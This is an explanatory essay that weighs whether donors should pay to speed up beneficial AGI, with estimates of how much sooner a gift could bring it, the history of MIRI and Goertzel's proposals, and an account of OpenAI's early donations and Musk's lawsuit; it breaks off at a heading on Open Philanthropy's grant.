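# Should donors pay to speed up beneficial artificial general intelligence?

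## The question and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it, and some instead define it as an AI that could do most of the work people are now paid to do. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

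For about a quarter of a century, a small number of researchers have asked wealthy donors to pay for AGI to arrive sooner. They usually hope AGI will do many decades' worth of human research in a few years, and so end disease, ageing and poverty. Some donors have paid. OpenAI launched in 2015 with philanthropic pledges, and the Astera Institute, a California nonprofit, funds AGI research today.

### Three questions in one slogan

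Beneficial AGI is AGI that does what its makers and the public would endorse, and whose gains are widely shared. Acceleration means making AGI arrive earlier than it otherwise would, measured in days or years. The counterfactual effect of a gift is the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it.

A laboratory's progress is a poor guide to how much a gift to it speeds up AGI. Suppose a gift lets a laboratory reach an important result in 2028 instead of 2030. If a rival would have published the same result in 2028 anyway, the gift has not brought AGI any closer.

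The slogan "fund beneficial AGI" runs together three questions:

- Can a gift of the size on offer change the date at which AGI arrives?
- Would an earlier date be good?
- Is this the best use of the money?

The answers are independent. A donor may be sure that AGI would be beneficial but find that a gift would not change when it arrives. Another may find that a gift would bring AGI forward by a year and see that as a reason not to give. A donor who answers yes to the first two questions may still know of a vaccine programme that would save more lives for the same money.

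The word "beneficial" also makes the question ambiguous. A donor can pay for AGI to come sooner, assuming it will be beneficial, or pay for work that makes it more likely to be beneficial whenever it comes. The first organisation to raise money for AGI on these grounds began by trying to speed it up and ended by trying to make it more likely to be beneficial.

### The Singularity Institute's change of aim

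On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, published *The Plan to Singularity*, a long proposal for a nonprofit that would bring about the "Singularity", by which he meant the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky (2000) wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less capable than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, each time using the intelligence it had gained.

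He wanted to hurry because he expected nanotechnology, meaning machines built molecule by molecule, to produce weapons that could kill everyone, and he thought that only a smarter-than-human mind could reliably prevent this. He estimated that if the world carried on at its current rate, AI would arrive in 2020, while nanotechnology had at least an even chance of arriving by 2010. AI therefore had to arrive at least ten years early, so he set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. Given those stakes, he wrote, humanity could not be choosy about the kind of Singularity it got.

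This was an argument for acceleration in the strict sense, because it stated how many years to gain and why. It depended entirely on the nanotechnology forecast, which was wrong, so a donor who accepted the argument in 2000 would have paid to beat a deadline that did not exist. The predicted weapons had not appeared by 2010 and have not appeared since.

Yudkowsky guessed that only about $100,000 would start the work and that $300,000 would keep it going for three years, with one or two full-time developers at first. He thought a staff of a couple of dozen could probably reach the Singularity given unlimited time, so the case for giving more was that it would get them there sooner. In the long run, he expected most of the money to come from Silicon Valley millionaires.

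Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. In the history on its website, MIRI gives its founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". It says it turned towards alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to, between 2000 and 2003.

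The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was using the word "Friendly" well before it stopped trying to speed up AI. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a public chronology (Timelines), quotes early tax filings that give the Institute's mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treated it as an open question whether a new mind would be benevolent or hostile.

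Yudkowsky's later account explains how the two could coexist. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled that he had accepted friendliness as a consideration without believing, at a gut level, that the project could fail. He had made careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and had answered anyone who urged delay with the standard reply that less careful rivals would get there first. In late 2002 he reviewed his own designs from 1997 and concluded that, to the extent they were coherent at all, they would have killed everyone. From then on, his rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

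Yudkowsky changed his mind about his own designs, which does not settle the matter for anyone else's. It does bear on how much a donor should trust a founder's confidence, because he had written about the risk of a fundamental mistake and argued that it was worth taking.

The Institute did not drop AGI development at once. Timelines records that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, became its director of research in 2007, and that an Institute grant helped found his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008. He left the post in 2010, after the Institute moved away from OpenCog. MIRI has since reversed its founding position. It now regards human extinction as the default result of superintelligence and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

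### Goertzel, Legg and the case for trying harder

Goertzel kept to the original aim. In 2006 he argued that AGI was ten years away "if we really, really try". The condition matters more than the number because it makes the date depend on effort, which a donor can fund. It also means that the forecast was not refuted when 2016 passed without AGI, since the large, well-funded attempt that Goertzel had in mind had not taken place.

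He did not share the Institute's fears. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* he distinguished the modest claim that advanced AGI carries risks, including to humanity's existence, from the stronger claim that anyone who builds it without proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He wrote that he had not yet found a clear logical argument for the stronger claim.

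Shane Legg, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made the most practical proposal of the period. He wrote in 2009 that the Institute was betting on a single, tightly constrained approach and was therefore almost certain to fail. He wanted a parent body that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising AGI teams, dropping those that stalled and taking on new teams with new ideas. General safety work would continue in the background. Once one team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

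Legg's scheme is still the clearest model of a possible acceleration fund. Its weak point is the timing of the last step, which works only if someone recognises serious progress while there is still time to act and the leading team then agrees to change its priorities. A commenter replying to Legg beneath Yudkowsky's 2008 essay raised the more basic objection that there is no point in carrying out a plan faster unless it is known to lead to a good outcome.

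*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the views of experts at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for AGI research. The experts thought that human-level AI in the near term deserved serious consideration, but they doubted that massive funding would have much impact, especially if it went to relatively few approaches. Legg's portfolio of teams would address the worry about concentration, but not the general doubt. The experts' doubt is somewhat more credible because it ran against their own interests and those of Goertzel, who was looking for funding at the time.

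### The donor's argument

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the Singularity Institute's best-known donor after he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06. A later appeal, the Singularity Institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, quoted the test he applied: "Where can a small amount make a big difference?" Thiel was talking about research on making AI friendly, but the case for paying to speed up beneficial AGI relies on the same test. The strongest version of that case is as follows.

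1. Beneficial AGI would greatly reduce death, illness and poverty, and people suffer these losses every day that it is absent.
2. The date of its arrival depends on how much work people do towards it, and lack of money holds some of that work back.
3. A gift can pay for work of this kind that nobody else would pay for in time, and so bring the date forward.
4. The gift would not raise the chance of catastrophe, or would raise it by too little to cancel the gain.
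5. No other use of the same money would do more good.

Therefore the donor should make the gift.

The second and third premises answer the question of whether a gift can change the date. The first and fourth concern whether an earlier date is good, and the fifth concerns the best use of the money. The argument needs all five, but it does not need a large effect on the date. Let T be the number of days by which the gift brings AGI forward, and B the good that each day of earlier arrival does. Let R be the amount by which the gift raises the probability of catastrophe, and L the loss if catastrophe happens. Let A be the good that the same money would do in its best alternative use. The gift is then worth making if

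T × B − R × L > A.

If B is as large as the advocates believe, a gift that gains a single day could do more good than most charity. But L is also enormous, so an increase in risk far too small to measure could wipe out the gain. A donor who relies on a tiny T multiplied by a huge B therefore cannot dismiss R because it is tiny.

### What has changed since 2010

The argument developed when AGI research had almost no money. In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly* (2010), Goertzel described a project that moved slowly on whatever his company, Novamente, could spare from commercial work, while enthusiasts asked him whether faster progress would take a "Manhattan Project". The third premise was easy to believe then, because hardly anyone else was funding the research and a gift was unlikely to duplicate what others would have done.

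In the following years, the start-up Vicarious raised $15 million from the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures and the investment firm Founders Fund. Soon afterwards, the forum post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* asked what would happen if this set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years. It estimated that a third of the money would buy about 1,500 person-years of basic research. It called this scenario one of the worst cases, because the researchers would have strong incentives to succeed and weak ones to be safe.

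As of 2026, AGI research is one of the best-funded activities in the world, and companies supply nearly all of the money. In 2000 Yudkowsky hoped that an AI able to help programmers find their errors might one day support an industry. Commercial systems now write and debug whole programs on request. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and their successors are stronger. A donor who believes that AGI has already arrived has nothing left to speed up. If it hasn't arrived, it is much closer than it was when Goertzel and Legg wrote, and far more people are working on it.

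The same boom has created a new class of donor. In July 2026, Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic have perhaps $400 billion in charitable assets. He was speaking in a public conversation, which the magazine Asterisk printed as *What should we do about all this AI money?* If these donors spend a tenth of their assets each year, they will spend $40 billion, about five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though this would add less than 10% to total charitable giving in the United States.

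Berger stressed that these figures depend on the valuations of two volatile companies. The political theorist Rob Reich, who was speaking with him, thought they could be far too high or far too low. Giving rates among the wealthy have tended to be 1% or 1.5% a year, which on $400 billion would yield only $4 billion to $6 billion. Much of the money could also sit for years in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and require no minimum yearly payout. But people who expect AGI within ten or twenty years, and material abundance after it, have a reason to spend quickly, since fewer causes may need their money later. Reich put the upper end at $50 billion or even $100 billion a year.

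The OpenAI Foundation owns roughly half of the assets. According to Reich, it has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. That is more than twice the forum post's figure for a decade of AGI projects, and about 0.5% of the foundation's share of the $400 billion. Berger expects it to become a private foundation eventually, which would have to pay out 5% a year, or about $10 billion at the same valuation.

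None of this money is set aside for acceleration, and Berger expects large increases in giving to AI safety and to beneficial uses of AI. But it changes the position of any donor who might pay for acceleration, because the fortunes come from companies already racing to build AGI, and the new donor with the largest endowment is the foundation attached to one of them.

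## Estimating how much sooner a gift would bring AGI

In the donor's argument, T is the number of days by which a gift brings AGI forward. Nobody can observe T, because nobody can see what would have happened without the gift. A donor can only estimate it, and the method depends on where the money goes. If the gift funds work that large companies already pay for, the donor can compare its size with their spending. If it funds an approach the companies ignore, their spending is a poor guide, and the estimate depends on the chance that the approach works.

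### The share method

The share method treats the gift as a small addition to a very large budget:

T = (G ÷ S) × e × D

G is the gift, S is what the world spends on reaching AGI over the same period, and D is the length of the period in days. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when spending rises by 1%. Progress speeds up in proportion to spending if e is 1, but returns are diminishing if e is 0.5, because 1% more money then makes progress only 0.5% faster.

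A gift of $1 billion, spent in one year, would equal 0.14% of the roughly $725 billion in capital spending that Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. If progress rises in proportion to spending (e = 1), the field makes 0.14% more progress that year, which is about half a day's worth. It then reaches every later result, including AGI, half a day sooner, as long as the gift's results reach whoever is in the lead. The gain falls to six hours if e is 0.5 and to under two and a half hours if e is 0.2. A gift of $10 million would bring AGI at most seven minutes sooner.

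The spending figure has barely moved since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the four companies' combined plans at $720 billion to $740 billion at the end of October. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The total was about $640 billion in January, so their plans grew within a year by roughly eighty times the value of the gift. Fitzgerald thinks the companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, and at that level $1 billion would buy about nine hours.

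Capital spending is only a rough stand-in for S. Some of it has little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending. Many of the new servers will run existing products for customers instead of training better models. The spending also buys buildings and equipment that will be used for many years. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40. The $725 billion therefore overstates what the companies spend on reaching AGI in a year, and makes the gift look too small.

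But the figure leaves out researchers' salaries and every company except these four. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analysts TrendForce that also covers Oracle and four Chinese companies. TrendForce expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

A narrower measure uses the accounts that the AI company Anthropic published in October to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, or about $11.9 billion a year. If all the world's laboratories together spend ten times as much, which is a guess, S is about $119 billion.

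| What S counts | S per year | What $1 billion buys if e is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing at ten times Anthropic's level (a guess) | $119 billion | 3 days |
| Capital spending of four US companies, 2026 | $730 billion | 12 hours |
| Capital spending of nine US and Chinese companies, 2026 | $957 billion | 9 hours |
| The same nine companies, 2027 forecast | $1.5 trillion | 6 hours |

The narrowest figure is probably closest to the quantity in the formula, because it counts only money spent on better models, but it is also the least certain. Even so, the estimates in the table range only from a few hours to a few days, for a sum that very few donors could give.

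### How far progress responds to money

AGI research has no settled value for e, partly because the field has no agreed unit of progress. The four companies now spend roughly three times what they spent two years ago, according to New York Times figures in IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. If e were 1 and capital spending were the right measure, one month of 2026 would bring as much progress as three months of 2024. But some of the extra money has not bought extra machines, since Meta attributed one increase in its spending forecast to higher component prices.

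The experts at AGI-09, who doubted that massive funding would have much impact, at least tried to guess at its effect. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe how they asked 21 of them when AI would reach four milestones:

- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about eight years old
- passing the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to seem human
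- doing science worthy of a Nobel prize
- going beyond human ability.

They then asked how the dates would change if $100 billion a year went into AGI research.

*AGI-09 Survey*, a review of the survey by the research group AI Impacts, notes that some participants saw the sum given as $1 billion because of a typing error. Participants, who had seen one figure or the other, moved their dates by only a few years. Without the extra money, their median date for a 50% chance that AI would pass the Turing test was 2040.

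The error matters a lot to a donor, because gaining a few years would be a modest return on $100 billion a year but a bargain at $1 billion a year. The combined result does not show which of the two the participants were predicting.

Their reasons are more useful than the dates they gave. Several thought massive funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. One expected the funding to corrupt the field and suppress dissenting views. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and many feared that funders would choose badly. One argued that AGI would grow out of tools that take time to mature, even in a crash programme. Several cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government effort built around a single approach, as a warning.

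Twenty-one people is a small sample, and six of them were PhD students. AI Impacts observes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about when AGI will arrive. The participants were also answering a hypothetical question about a field with almost no money. Since then, companies have spent far more than $100 billion a year, much of it on training very large neural networks, and AI systems that hold convincing conversations arrived long before 2040. This is some evidence against the participants' scepticism, but it doesn't refute it, because investors paid for the largest systems only after smaller ones had shown promising results.

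Research funding can also achieve less than expected because a significant part of it goes to higher pay instead of more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research spending in the United States went on salaries. The number of scientists and engineers changes slowly because training one takes years, so when the government spends more, employers compete for much the same people and bid up their pay. Using survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If the same correction applied to AGI, the half day would shrink to eight or nine hours.

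The higher pay also affects employers who receive no funding. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on the politics of research funding, quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers who get no federal money but must pay their engineers more because the government has raised the going rate.

Goolsbee's logic applies to any input whose supply cannot grow quickly, although he studied government money in the last century and AGI research now spends much more of its budget on machines. Memory chips are a clear example in 2026. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that buyers have already reserved nearly all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Electricity is also short. A new data centre may wait years for a grid connection in northern Virginia and up to ten years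 in some parts of Europe, so several American projects are trying to generate their own power.

Even the richest companies cannot always spend what they have set aside. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft therefore had customers waiting and five times the value of the example gift ready to spend, but the capacity was not available to buy.

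In a market like this, a donor who spends $1 billion on chips mostly takes them from another buyer. The world gains no computing power, so AGI comes sooner only if the donor's laboratory uses the chips better than the other buyer would have. For example, it might train a new model on chips that the other buyer would have used to answer customers' questions. The gain is still only the difference in value between the two uses, which is less than the full value of the chips. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but these take years to open and may come too late if AGI is close.

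Experienced researchers are scarce for the same reason as Goolsbee's engineers. A new laboratory can offer higher salaries, but it will hire many of its staff from existing laboratories. Its effect on the date of AGI then depends on how much more those people achieve there than they would have in their old jobs.

Money could become scarce again. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. If total spending fell by half, the same $1 billion would buy a full day, and chips and power would be easier to get. A donor who wants a larger speedup by the share method therefore has some reason to wait for a slump, but waiting leaves less time for the gift to make a difference.

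### Crowding out and crowding in

So far, the calculation has assumed that a gift of $1 billion adds $1 billion to the world's spending. It may add less if it replaces money that others would have spent (crowding out), or more if it draws in money that they would not otherwise have spent (crowding in). The G in the formula should therefore be the gift, minus the money it replaces, plus the money it draws in.

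Crowding out is most likely at a leading AI company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the company's share filing, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A $1 billion gift would increase its cash by less than 1%. Anthropic says it is short of computing power, and it has already signed contracts to buy roughly $800 billion more. The gift would give its managers little reason to change their research plans, and would mainly save shareholders from contributing the same amount. The net addition and T would then both be close to zero.

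Crowding out is less likely at a university laboratory or a small nonprofit, which cannot simply raise the money from investors. A gift there may well pay for work that would not otherwise happen. But a small organisation is also less likely to be working at the front of the field, so its extra work may not bring AGI sooner.

The best evidence for crowding in comes from medicine. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examined grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2012. The government tends to fund fields that already look promising, so simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded fields would have been misleading. The researchers avoided this problem by using the way the NIH awards grants. Reviewers score each application, and each institute pays for the best-scoring ones in order until its budget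 runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are of nearly equal quality, so a research area that happens to have more of them just above it gets extra money by chance. The researchers then counted private companies' patents in the areas that got this extra money and the areas that did not.

They found that an extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure is net of any private research that the public money displaced. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so counting only patents for that disease would miss much of the effect.

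This result is more encouraging than Goolsbee's, but the two are compatible. Public money can raise researchers' pay and still give companies ideas they would not have had. It is doubtful that AI would show the same pattern. The NIH paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008, and most of its money went to basic science, which earns companies little direct profit. The large AI companies already do a lot of basic research themselves, and they have far more money than any outside funder. Patent counts also don't measure how much earlier the inventions arrived.

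Crowding in can make a large difference when it occurs. Suppose a donor's $1 billion leads investors to put $3 billion into the same work, money that would otherwise have gone outside AI. The gift then adds $4 billion in total and brings AGI two days sooner instead of half a day. OpenAI, which began with donors' pledges and later attracted far larger sums from investors, is the best-known possible case. But money that investors move from one AI laboratory to another adds nothing to the total.

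### The neglected-path method

The share method cannot capture the possibility that a small project finds something the large companies have missed. A second method is meant for that case:

T = p × Y

Here p is the probability that the gift opens a route to AGI that nobody else would have funded in time, and Y is the time that route would save. If p is 0.1% and Y is two years, T is 0.1% of 730 days, or about 0.7 days. That is slightly more time than $1 billion bought under the share method, and the project might cost a small fraction of that. The Astera Institute's AGI research is a bet of this kind.

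A figure like 0.1% usually comes from multiplying several guesses. A donor might reason like this:

- there is a 10% chance that the approach can lead to AGI at all
- if it can, there is a 10% chance that it gets there two years before the mainstream
- if so, there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have funded it in time
- there is a 20% chance that this particular gift is large enough to succeed.

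Multiplying these four numbers gives 0.1%. All four are estimates, and a reasonable person could easily double or halve each one. Doubling all four raises p to 1.6% and T to almost 12 days. Halving them all lowers p to about 0.006% and T to roughly one hour. The high and low results therefore differ by a factor of 256, although the inputs behind them each differ by only a factor of four.

Donors cannot determine a project's chance of success from past projects alone. A common statistical rule of thumb holds that after n failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. If fifty earlier projects had looked for a neglected route to AGI and all had failed, the true success rate could still be 6%. At that rate, a project that would save two years if it succeeded would bring AGI 44 days sooner on average. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%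 would take thousands of similar projects, and there have never been that many.

The method also tends to favour small gifts. Under the share method, $25 million buys about 18 minutes. A project that might save two years matches that with only a one in 58,000 chance of success. Hardly anyone would put a serious proposal's chances that low, so nearly all of them look better than the mainstream, and the comparison doesn't help a donor choose between them. The donor has to compare neglected projects with each other and ask what evidence would make one project's p higher than the rest.

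The scale of corporate spending lowers p. When companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, an approach is more likely to remain unfunded because well-informed people have looked at it and rejected it. Advocates of neglected paths can reply that companies need a commercial return, which encourages them to improve what already works, while a donor can be more patient. That reply is fair for an approach that would take many years to produce results, but weaker for one that promises quick results, because a company would have strong reason to try it.

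Y, the time a new route could save, also cannot exceed the time left before AGI would have arrived anyway. If mainstream research would reach AGI in four years, a project that needs three years to mature can save at most one. If early results look good, companies will probably copy them, which would make the route faster. The donor should then count only how much sooner the first convincing results came because of the gift.

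Opening a neglected path also means persuading people to work on it, which is expensive. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) examines NIH programmes that each set aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. It compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

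Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, based on which scientists chose to apply and how far their earlier work was from the topic. Scientists would have to expect about $4 million in funding to change their research by 30%, a common amount in his data. At that price, $25 million would redirect about six of them. The figure is only a loose guide for AI because these were established biomedical scientists, many with laboratories to run, but it suggests that a few small grants would not redirect a whole field.

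The published version of Myers's research, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), is somewhat more encouraging. Myers again found that switching costs were large, but the scientists who applied for the targeted grants also appeared to be more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. A donor might therefore do better to hold an open competition than to try to buy the time of particular people who would prefer to work on something else.

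### Goertzel's budget for an "AGI toddler"

Goertzel's 2010 proposal is a good test of the neglected-path method, because he gave both a price and a result. He wanted to build an "AGI toddler", a robot or a character in a virtual world with roughly the abilities of a small child, which his team would then teach and improve. On his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, he listed the staff he needed:

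- 10 programmers for the AI itself
- 5 programmers to make the software run efficiently on many machines
- 5 people for robotics and 5 for the virtual world
- a system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to look after the documentation
- Goertzel, his colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager.

At $130,000 each, pay and overheads for these 33 people came to $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to include computers and an office. The total over five years was $25 million. He thought it would be nearer $35 million in Silicon Valley and could be as little as $10 million in a cheaper country. The toddler might take three years, or seven or eight.

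The costs were reasonable, and a donor could have checked them line by line. It was much harder to check whether the staff could build an AGI with a toddler's abilities. Goertzel acknowledged that several research problems, each worthy of a doctoral thesis, still had to be solved, but he believed that all the parts of the design were very likely to work roughly as expected. That is demanding when there are many parts. If a design has ten essential parts, each with a 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 35%. At 80% each, it is 11%. About 40% of the design already existed as software, but he admitted that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of its abilities.

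In his undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, Goertzel expected human-level AGI between 2020 and 2035 without a massive injection of money. He thought it might take three to five years with hundreds of millions of dollars, spent very well. If a donor had taken this to mean that a successful gift would bring AGI ten years sooner, the expected gain would have been about 36 days at a 1% chance of success and just under four days at 0.1%. The choice between 1% and 0.1% would have depended almost entirely on how far the donor trusted Goertzel's judgement of his own design.

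He wrote that he had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford the project, and that many were interested but not confident it would succeed. He hoped that a striking demonstration would have the effect of Sputnik, the first satellite, and bring in money for his project and many others, which is known as crowding in. But he needed money to build the demonstration first.

In 2010 he had funding in sight for only a handful of people for two years. In December 2017 SingularityNET, an organisation he had founded to run an online marketplace for AI services, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. SingularityNET has supported work on OpenCog, whose developers have since been rebuilding the software under the name OpenCog Hyperon. They have released working code but have not shown a system with the general abilities of a small child.

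This is not a clean test of the 2010 budget, because the $36 million, though more than Goertzel had asked for, also had to pay for the marketplace and arrived seven years late. His defenders can still say that nobody ever funded the team he described. Even so, the later history should lower a donor's estimate of p. The AI systems that improved quickly came from a different approach and needed far more computing power than the existing computers Goertzel had written were enough. A donor who had paid for all 33 people in 2010 would most likely have gotten a better version of OpenCog without bringing AGI any closer.

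## Checking the estimate against earlier gifts to AI laboratories

Both ways of estimating T rest on guesses, so it helps to look at what happened when people funded AGI laboratories. Some of the money was given and some was invested. Investors own part of a company, may have a vote on its decisions, and can later sell their stake and spend the proceeds on something else, while donors to a nonprofit get no shares and no claim on later profits.

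OpenAI took gifts before it took investments. It is the best-documented case because one of its donors sued it, and the lawsuit made many private emails and notes public.

### What OpenAI's donors paid for

OpenAI started in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges, though it said at the time that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in its first few years. It later said it had received about $130 million in donations, or 13% of the pledged amount. The fullest account of its early years is FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling by federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders.

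Musk gave about $38 million, according to the ruling. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and another $12.7 million for the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020. Earlier reports gave a higher total, such as around $45 million in Fortune (2025).

OpenAI's founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, and speed was not their main aim. They agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that they would try to make it open source, that nobody would run OpenAI for private gain, and that safety would be "a first-class requirement". But most of the donated money paid for frontier research, so it could have brought AGI closer whether or not the donors wanted that.

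By 2017 the founders doubted that gifts would be enough, because they thought AGI would "ultimately require large amounts of capital". Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. In September Musk wrote that he would stop paying until the others committed to the nonprofit, because otherwise he was a fool giving free money to a start-up. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But in private notes that November, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie".

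Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Investors' and staff's earnings from the subsidiary were capped at a total above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after they reached that cap.

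Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times everything donors had given, and added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The first deal also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had read Altman's plans for a commercial venture and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had paid to bring talented researchers together in an open project so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

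In 2022 Altman told Microsoft that he wanted to restructure OpenAI again, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control. In October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. But the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%. The early gifts helped to create one of the largest charitable endowments in the world, though the original donors did not choose the terms.

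### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in August 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which legally obliges whoever holds the money to use it for a stated purpose. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that the donations had come without conditions (The Decoder, 2026).

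In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring while the case continued, and said it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). She thought the founders' emails were highly suggestive but did not by themselves show that Musk was likely to win.

Her January 2026 ruling, which sent the case to trial, matters to other donors because she rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor has no right to sue over how a charity uses a gift. Among other authorities, she cited a California case in which the court let a donor sue over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery that a university had allegedly failed to fill with a qualified person. In her view, Musk also kept his right to sue even though he had given his money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which had told him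 that he would no longer control it.

Musk dropped all but two of his original 26 claims before the trial, keeping breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and sought as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late.

The time limit was three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, while OpenAI said he should have known much earlier. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding that he had sued too late and dismissed both claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury ruled only on the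 time limit, so neither it nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors.

The dismissal may not be final. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a law firm's account written after 10 August, explains that other claims in the same case are still open, which normally prevents an immediate appeal. Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but at that point the judge had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal. The judge had also appointed a mediator to help settle the whole dispute. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still gave the May decision as the outcome and reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

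Two related cases that are easy to confuse with this one do not concern Musk's gifts. His companies are suing OpenAI in Texas over competition in chatbots, with a trial due in March 2027. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that his AI company xAI has also gone to a federal appeals court over trade secrets.

The $134 billion is the part of OpenAI's value that an expert witness traced to Musk's donations, and it is about 3,500 times what he gave. As Schrager describes, the witness was still testifying when the clerk announced that the jury had reached a verdict, so the court never ruled on the figure. The figure would not help to estimate T in any case, because the counterfactual effect depends on who else would have funded OpenAI, and dividing a company's value among its early funders does not show that.

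### Open Philanthropy's grant

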